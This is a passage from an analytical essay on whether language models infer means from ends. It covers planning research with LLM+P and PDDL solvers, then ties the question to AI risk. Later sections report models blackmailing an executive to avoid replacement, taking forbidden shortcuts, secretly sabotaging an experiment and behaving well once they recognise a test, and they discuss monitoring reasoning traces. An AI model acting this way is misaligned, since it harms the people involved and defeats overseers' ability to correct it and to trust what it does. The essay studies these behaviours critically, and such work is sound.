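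One of Nainani and colleagues' programming tasks comes closer to a chain of means. Gemma-2-2B had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, which can be done by sorting them. It began its program with "digits" because it was going to write "sort" next. When the researchers suppressed "sort", the model began differently and produced a program that failed. This shows that the plan to write "sort" led the model to write "digits". How the task led it to "sort" remains untested, and the model could have learned sorting as a standard recipe for such tasks.

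Work on a larger model has so far repeated the single step. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave the carrot line to Claude Opus 4.6. They had trained one copy of the model to describe activations in words and another to turn descriptions back into activations. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited it to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at the line break. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

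The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as a line that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat. The descriptions can also contain false details, so the edit is better evidence than they are. The edit shows forward planning in a much more capable model than Haiku, but it is weaker evidence about backward planning, because a mouse fits the same comparison as a rabbit and the earlier words hardly needed to change.

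*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports the closest result on a sequence of sub-goals. It studies attention heads that retrieve the next operation from the task description in programming tasks with several operations. The researchers replaced what these heads read with the corresponding activations from a run where a different operation came next. The model then carried out the other run's operation about 94% of the time, even when the two runs used different programming languages.

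This is strong evidence that a represented sub-goal controls what the model does over many tokens. But the heads read the operations from the task description, so the model only has to keep its place in a sequence it was given. The experiment would give evidence about whether the model works out a chain of means if the description gave only the final result and the rules, and the model had to derive the operation that the heads then read.

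## If a model hands the problem to a solver, which of them does the means-end inference?

Some language-model planners leave the search for a plan to another program. In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 translated requests from English into PDDL, a classical planner found the plan, and GPT-4 translated the plan back into English. GPT-4 wrote only the task file, which gives the starting state and the goal. A human expert had already written the domain file, which describes the actions. GPT-4 alone, given a worked example, solved 30% of the Blocksworld problems, while LLM+P solved 90%.

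### From a request to a plan

One of Liu and colleagues' requests starts with five blocks in a single stack, ordered 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 from top to bottom. The user wants 1 on 2, 3 on 5, and 4 on 1. When GPT-4 planned this by itself, its fourth step put block 2 on block 5, although block 3 was already there. The table shows how LLM+P handles the same request.

| Stage | Content | Who supplies it | Its part in the inference |
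|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | (on b1 b2), (on b3 b5), (on b4 b1) | GPT-4 | The end |
| Starting state | The order of the stack; b1 on the table; b5 clear; hand empty | GPT-4 | Which preconditions already hold |
| Actions | Stacking x on y requires holding x and makes "x on y" true, and so on | Human expert | The general links from means to ends |
| Plan | Put 5 on the table, 3 on 5, 4 on the table, 2 on the table, 1 on 2, and 4 on 1 (12 actions) | Classical planner | The choice of particular means |

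The domain file contains the general fact that unstacking a block clears the one below it. Only the planner's search establishes that moving block 2 will free block 1, which can then go on top of block 2.

GPT-4 could still get the translation wrong. Without an example translation, LLM+P solved no problems in any of the seven domains tested. Given no example for the five-block problem, GPT-4 left out the fact that block 1 was on the table. This makes the goal unreachable, because the hand can pick up block 1 only from the table or from another block, and the file puts it on neither.

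### How accurate is the translation?

The best models now translate English into PDDL well if someone else supplies the domain file. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave models up to three attempts at each problem. In three classical domains where a program could compare meanings, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched the reference file in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the problem set and prompt. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 27% to 84%. Much of the English was close to PDDL, so these figures may overstate the models' ability to translate.

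Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, used less formal language. Employees of their company wrote 90 goals, many without knowing PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed using the domain files. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the 90 goals correctly, and the most common error was writing a PDDL goal for an inexpressible one instead of explaining the problem.

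A solver can't detect this kind of error, because its only input is the files. On one set of problems, the planner solved 65% of GPT-4.1-mini's files, but only 27% of the files matched the English description. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, found a smaller gap for LLM+P with GPT-4o, which solved 35.5% of problems but only 28.3% faithfully. Of the solvable files that changed the task, about 35% misdescribed an action, 31% weakened the goal and 16% left out a constraint. When the researchers trained a smaller model only to make the solver succeed, it changed the task in 36% of the problems it solved.

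If a model writes the domain file for the car-wash question but omits the precondition that the car must be at the car wash, the solver could return "walk to the car wash, wash the car". A plan validator using the same file would accept that plan.

A model can also mistake a means for part of the end. The system in *TESS* (2026) translates 96% of goals correctly. But when told to grab two objects and make sure both are inside a container, the model may add "holding" both objects to the goal. Grabbing them was only a way to get them into the container. The robot can't still be holding them once they are inside, so the planner finds no plan.

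### When the model writes more than the goal

In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, the model also writes the actions' preconditions and effects from short descriptions of what each action changes. A planner solved 53% of problems using files that DeepSeek-v4-flash wrote in a single pass, and 71% using files from GPT-5-mini. Checking each action and revising the files after failed searches raised these figures to 95% and 93%. The revised files contained 98% to 99% of the correct preconditions, but the planner still solved fewer than half the problems in a cocktail-mixing domain. The success rates depend on the model's own version of the rules, so a missing precondition could make a problem easier and raise the score.

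Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, think translation is too small a role for a language model. In their LLM-Modulo framework, the model writes whole plans and external checkers reject the bad ones, sometimes with feedback on what is wrong or how to fix it. This raised success to 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds, but only to about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where the model rarely wrote a plausible plan. Any plan that passes is valid by the checkers' rules, but the system can return only plans that the model writes.

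A model can also help a search program decide where to look. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models to write a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. The search tries the states with the lowest estimates first. For each domain, they collected 25 heuristics from a model and kept the one that worked best on training problems. The same planner solved 373 of 720 test problems with DeepSeek-R1's heuristics and 243 with a standard heuristic.

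For Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic adds up, over all misplaced blocks,

1 + 2 × (number of blocks on top of it).

In the three-block problem, C starts on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A block counts as misplaced if it isn't on the block the goal requires. The estimate starts at 4, with 3 for A and 1 for B. Unstacking C lowers it to 2. Once C is on the table, putting B on C lowers the estimate to 1, while putting A on B raises it to 3 because B is now misplaced with a block on top. The formula therefore steers the search away from the order that traps a planner working on one goal at a time.

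In some tests for *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) used no search. Their models wrote a policy for each domain, a program that chooses the next action from the current state. These policies solved 563 of 900 problems, compared with 557 for the planner LAMA. They solved every problem in six domains and none in Sokoban or Floortile. The total rose to 630 when the researchers used search in the domains where it had done better on training problems. Some of the policies' delivery plans were up to 100 times as costly as LAMA's.

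### Does the solver infer while the model translates?

In LLM+P, the classical planner does the means-end inference. It chooses steps because they lead to the goal, and it meets all four conditions. GPT-4 has to represent the goal to write it down, but it doesn't choose any steps. It could write the same task file without knowing what stacking requires.

The planner can also find means that GPT-4 misses. Liu and colleagues asked a robot to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can. On its own, GPT-4 planned to deliver the bottle and then come back for the can, a plan with a cost of 31. The planner had the robot carry the bottle to the can, put the bottle down, throw the can away and pick the bottle up again, which brought the cost to 22. The user hadn't asked for the bottle to be put down there, but doing so freed the gripper for the can.

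Someone who accepts the taking condition will deny that the planner infers, because the planner doesn't take its premises to support its conclusion. But this doesn't mean that GPT-4 makes the inference, because GPT-4 never draws the conclusion.

### Does the model supply the premises and leave the solver the bookkeeping?

This view is more plausible when the model writes the actions. In the car wash problem, nearly all the difficulty is in stating the precondition that the car must be at the car wash. Once a file states it, finding the plan is trivial. In the five-block problem, by contrast, the rules are simple and the difficulty is in combining them.

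Supplying a premise, however hard it was to find, is different from drawing a conclusion from it. If a friend tells Papineau that the barber in Camden Town is ill and Papineau goes elsewhere, the friend supplied the premise and Papineau made the inference. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly distinguish acquiring planning knowledge from assembling it into a plan. A model that writes correct preconditions has represented links from means to ends, but the solver uses those links to choose the steps.

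### Does the joint system infer?

The four conditions can apply to a model and a solver together. This is the most natural reading of LLM-Modulo, because the model proposes plans without necessarily checking them, and the checkers accept or reject them. Together they return a plan because it reaches the goal, which is a form of forward search. The model may also do means-end inference itself if it uses a checker's explanation to repair a plan.

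LLM+P as a whole meets the conditions less fully than its planner does. If a user changes the goal in the request, the plan changes. But if the user adds that every block must be wiped before anything goes on it, GPT-4 can't add the new precondition because it doesn't write the domain file. A system whose model also writes the action definitions could add it.

Even if we credit the joint system with means-end inference, we still don't know whether the language model does any. If users entered the goal and starting state in a form, the planner would choose the same steps without GPT-4.

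### Calling a solver as a means

Someone who has decided to get a haircut in Camden Town might type the barber's address into a route planner, which works out the turns. She may not know why turning left helps, but she turns left because she believes the route leads to the barber, and she would stop following it if she learned the map was out of date. She made a means-end inference when she decided to use the route planner, even though she didn't work out the route.

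A language model that can choose whether to call a solver could be in the same position. LLM+P is not, because Liu and colleagues assume the system already knows when to use the solver. To test a model that has the choice, an experimenter could tell it that the solver's domain file is out of date, or give it a problem that needs only one step. A model that still called the solver whenever a request mentioned blocks would resemble the one that picked up useless keys.

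Calling a solver isn't always a better means than planning directly. *Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) tested open models on workflow problems whose shortest plans had at most eight steps. The best model wrote valid plans for 86% of the solvable problems, and no model translated the problems into a structured format that reliably. A model that understood its own abilities would therefore sometimes plan without a solver.

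### Models that write their own solvers

The division of labour is less clear when the model also writes the solver. Corrêa and colleagues describe an earlier system in which a model wrote Python code to list the possible next states and recognise the goal, and a standard search algorithm then used that code. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025), a model writes heuristics for problems specified in ordinary program code, including some that are hard to express in PDDL. A model that also wrote and ran the search algorithm would not need an external solver.

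The running program would still choose the steps, just as the route planner would choose the turns even if its user had programmed it herself. But the model might have made a means-end inference in writing the program, by including each part because of how it helps find a plan. This is especially important for a policy that runs without search, which, like the table-first recipe, may contain no representation of why its steps work. Any inference about the reasons would then have happened when the model wrote the policy.

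Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that the models weren't just retrieving programs by their wording. When they replaced the names in the PDDL files with meaningless symbols, the policies still solved every problem in three domains, though they did much worse in Blocksworld and one other domain. They also picked the best of several programs for each domain, which explains some of the success. Adding a precondition to a domain with meaningless names and asking for a new policy would be a more direct test. If the new program satisfied the precondition before taking the action that needed it, the model would probably have used the rule when it wrote the program.

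## Why would it matter for AI risk whether models infer means from ends?

A model that can work out which steps a new rule requires might also find steps that its users never wanted. A well-known argument about advanced AI assumes that capable systems will do this. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). They hold that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running and acquiring resources. Researchers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. In outline, the argument has four premises:

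1. An AI system has a final goal that takes time to achieve.
2. For most such goals, staying in operation and having more resources would help.
3. The system works this out, and protects itself or acquires resources for that reason.
4. Nothing else the system wants or has learned outweighs that reason.

Suppose a company asks an assistant to cut the company's electricity bill over the next year. The assistant can't do this once someone has switched it off, so the second premise holds however the assistant works. The third premise does depend on how it works. The assistant has to use means-end inference to connect being switched off with failing to cut the bill, although nobody taught it to prevent a shutdown.

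A system could also resist shutdown even if the third premise did not hold. Reinforcement learning might strengthen a habit of avoiding interruptions, or the system might imitate a story in which a computer refuses to be switched off. The instrumental convergence thesis would not explain such behaviour, and the behaviour would not be direct evidence for it.

If a model replays patterns, we would expect it to misbehave mainly in situations that resemble stories or examples from its training, and it may take a harmful step that achieves nothing. If it infers means from ends, we would expect it to find harmful steps in unfamiliar situations too, unless its other goals rule them out, and to drop a step that no longer serves its goal. One model can do some of both, as GPT-OSS-20B did when it mostly ignored useless keys but sometimes fetched one.

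### The blackmail tests

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in a fictional company. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, which repeats the test on smaller models, describes an AI agent called Alex that has access to the company's email and the goal of serving American interests. Alex learns from the emails that a new executive is taking the company in a more global direction, will replace Alex at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

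The models seem to have combined separate facts into a plan nobody had asked for. But blackmail over an affair is also a stock plot. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare such studies to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language, in which trainers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. They point out that Anthropic's scenario blocked other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They also compare a language model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster reveals little about their behavior offstage.

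*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* replies that high blackmail rates in models from every major provider show a real phenomenon. The phenomenon is real, but its consistency across providers doesn't favour inference, because their models have presumably absorbed many of the same stories. A better reply to the actor comparison is that Claude blackmailed much more often when it treated the scenario as real in its reasoning, a finding that *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) discusses. This difference counts against the comparison because an actor doesn't need to believe the play is real. However, a model that had learned to behave well in tests would show the same difference.

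Anthropic's later explanation is close to the sceptics'. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that Claude took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems do in science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

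This is good evidence that stories affect the behaviour, but not that the model was replaying a story. The new stories may have changed what the model was willing to do, which concerns the fourth premise. The model could still have worked out how blackmail would prevent the shutdown.

*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* separates the two pressures on Alex, with 100 runs of each version.

| | Goal conflict and threat of replacement | Goal conflict only | Threat only | Neither |
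|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent that valued survival only as a means to its goal might well behave like this. If the company still shared Alex's goal, a replacement could pursue it just as well, so Alex would have little reason to resist. But a story also works better with both a conflict and a deadline, so we can't tell from this result which explanation is right. A sequel, *From 8B to Frontier*, reports that DeepSeek Chat resorted to blackmail in 24% of runs when it faced a threat of replacement but no goal conflict. That blackmail is harder to explain as a means to the assigned goal. The model may have been following a familiar story about shutdown, or treating survival as an end.

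Removing one pressure can also mislead through circular analysis, as Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Propensity Inference*. Suppose researchers keep adjusting a scenario that includes a threat until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the researchers selected the version that happened to produce the most misbehaviour.

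### Does it matter whether the harmful step works?

Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, reduced this problem by adjusting their scenarios on random combinations of conditions and models. They ran 23 models, up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, more than 600,000 times in 11 simulated workplaces. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees, and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing it. The researchers varied 12 features of the scenarios independently, including whether the harmful step would achieve its purpose. They measured how much each change multiplied the odds of misbehaviour,

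odds = P(misbehaves) ÷ P(doesn't misbehave).

On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts about the same as a rise from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds.

Giving the model a goal and putting that goal in conflict with what people wanted both had large effects on misbehaviour, but whether the harmful step would work had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that prominent features of the story drove the misbehaviour more than the consequences of misbehaving did. They add that they don't know whether the models noticed when a step would fail. Goal conflicts were often described over several paragraphs, while the signs of whether the step would work tended to be subtler.

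In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko made the usefulness of a shortcut much easier to see. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model has to keep a cloud service from slowing down for lack of funds, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the required approval. Across eight versions of the tasks, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those.

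| Change to the task | Change in how often models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Official procedure blocked, shortcut still forbidden | +15.7 percentage points |
| Shortcut permitted instead of forbidden | +6.2 points |
| Rules about the shortcut made vague | +4.8 points |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6 points |

Making the task more critical had no comparable effect. This counts against the explanation that the model was acting out a drama in this case, since such a model should have responded to higher stakes. The last row of the table is the cleanest test of the link from means to end, because both versions permit the shortcut and differ only in whether it is useful. The effect is small, about 16 trials in 210. Because the shortcut was permitted, the result doesn't show that models break rules because breaking them is useful.

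The first row does involve breaking rules. Models usually tried the official procedure first and turned to the shortcut when it failed. They may have inferred that only the shortcut would now work, or they may have learned from training on similar computer tasks to try whatever tool is left after an error. A version of the task in which the official procedure is blocked and the shortcut is also useless would distinguish these explanations.

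The two studies are compatible. Models seem to respond to whether a step works when they are doing an assigned task and can see the official route fail. There is less evidence that they do so in scenarios about their own replacement, where the instrumental convergence thesis matters most.

A model offered a harmless alternative might switch to it because it infers means from ends, or because the offer reminds it of the rules. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an experiment in which giving ten models an official way to escalate the problem cut blackmail from 38.73% to 1.21%, and either explanation may apply. In a follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 trials when the official procedure was blocked. Giving them an accepted way to report the obstacle reduced this to 4 of 18, but so did reminding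 them of the policy.

### Plans that people can read

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated research laboratory in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment. In 11 of 20 runs, it secretly altered the work so that the experiment would have no effect. In the reasoning trace of one run, it decided against cancelling the job because the team would notice and probably restart it. The model appears to have dropped one means because it wouldn't achieve the end, and then looked for another. However, the researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures, and they don't report a version in which cancelling would have worked.

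Anyone reading that trace could have seen the plan before the model carried it out. Smaller models also write down harmful options they don't take. In *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a keyword search found that Ministral 8B mentioned using the affair as leverage in 99 of 100 responses but sent blackmail in only 18. A monitor that flagged such text would raise many false alarms but also catch most of the blackmail.

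A model that plans only in its activations could scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its output, which Hanna and Ameisen give as a reason for studying planning inside language models. So far, researchers have found only short plans in activations, such as choosing a rhyme before writing the line. Long plans still seem to depend on written text, so monitoring that text is useful even though it can leave out what drove the model's choice. If models learn to make longer plans without writing them down, monitors will need tools that read activations, and researchers will need causal interventions to check that those tools have found the plan the model is using.

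### Isn't a retrieved plan just as dangerous?

Harm depends on what a system does. A model that blackmails an executive does the same harm whether it worked out the plan itself or copied it from a novel. A system that replays patterns can be worse in one respect, because it may do harm that serves no purpose. For deciding whether to give a particular model access to email, how often it misuses email matters more than how it arrives at the misuse.

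Summerfield and colleagues answer a related objection, that a capacity for scheming is dangerous whether or not a model tends to use it. They accept that the capacity creates a risk, but a lesser one, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This reply is about where a model's ends come from, but a compliant model could still infer a harmful means to an end its user supplied, as the assistant with the electricity bill might, unless the user had thought to forbid it.

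How a model arrives at harmful plans affects how we should expect it to behave outside the test. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* argues that training a model not to blackmail leaves the underlying motive in place, and that this motive will appear in another form. That follows if the model still has that end and infers means from it. If the model was only replaying a story, there may be no such motive, and the main concern would be other stories it might replay.

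Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests. The model's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on 28 times as much text modelled on the tests. If the model had only matched situations to stored examples, the closest examples should have helped most. It must have learned something more general, though that could be a broad disposition to act well rather than an inference about consequences.

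The distinction also affects which tests to trust. If a system replays patterns, good behaviour in one scenario is weak evidence of how it will behave in a scenario that resembles different stories. In *From 8B to Frontier*, Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone but leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs. If a system infers means, good behaviour is weak evidence unless misbehaving would have served its goal. Such a system might also behave well in order to pass the test, which Arghal and colleagues give as a reason to examine internal representations as well as behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never blackmailed anyone in the sequel's tests, but it also identified the scenario as a test, so the experiment can't show whether it would refuse as consistently elsewhere.

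### Features to manage

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that we should not expect to eliminate instrumental goals as if they were software bugs. The argument uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which an end makes certain means necessary, as a house requires bricks and beams. Similarly, a system given a long-term end in a world of limited resources may need to acquire resources even though nobody specified that goal. Fourie would therefore manage these goals, for example by restricting what a system can do or how far ahead it plans. Fourie also allows that similar behaviour can arise by accident, when training, a user's request and the setting interact in a way nobody foresaw.

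Hypothetical necessity supports the second premise of the convergence argument, but not the third or fourth. A house needs bricks, but a builder still has to recognize that need and fetch them. A system also doesn't have to adopt every means its task requires. In one of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' trials, GPT-5.5 could keep the cloud service running only by taking another team's credits. It reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

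Fourie's advice is still sound for systems that are good at inferring means. Designers can't list every harmful step such a system might find, so forbidding known ones won't be enough. They also have to consider which ends they give it, what it can access, and whether it can stop and report that a task can't be done within the rules.
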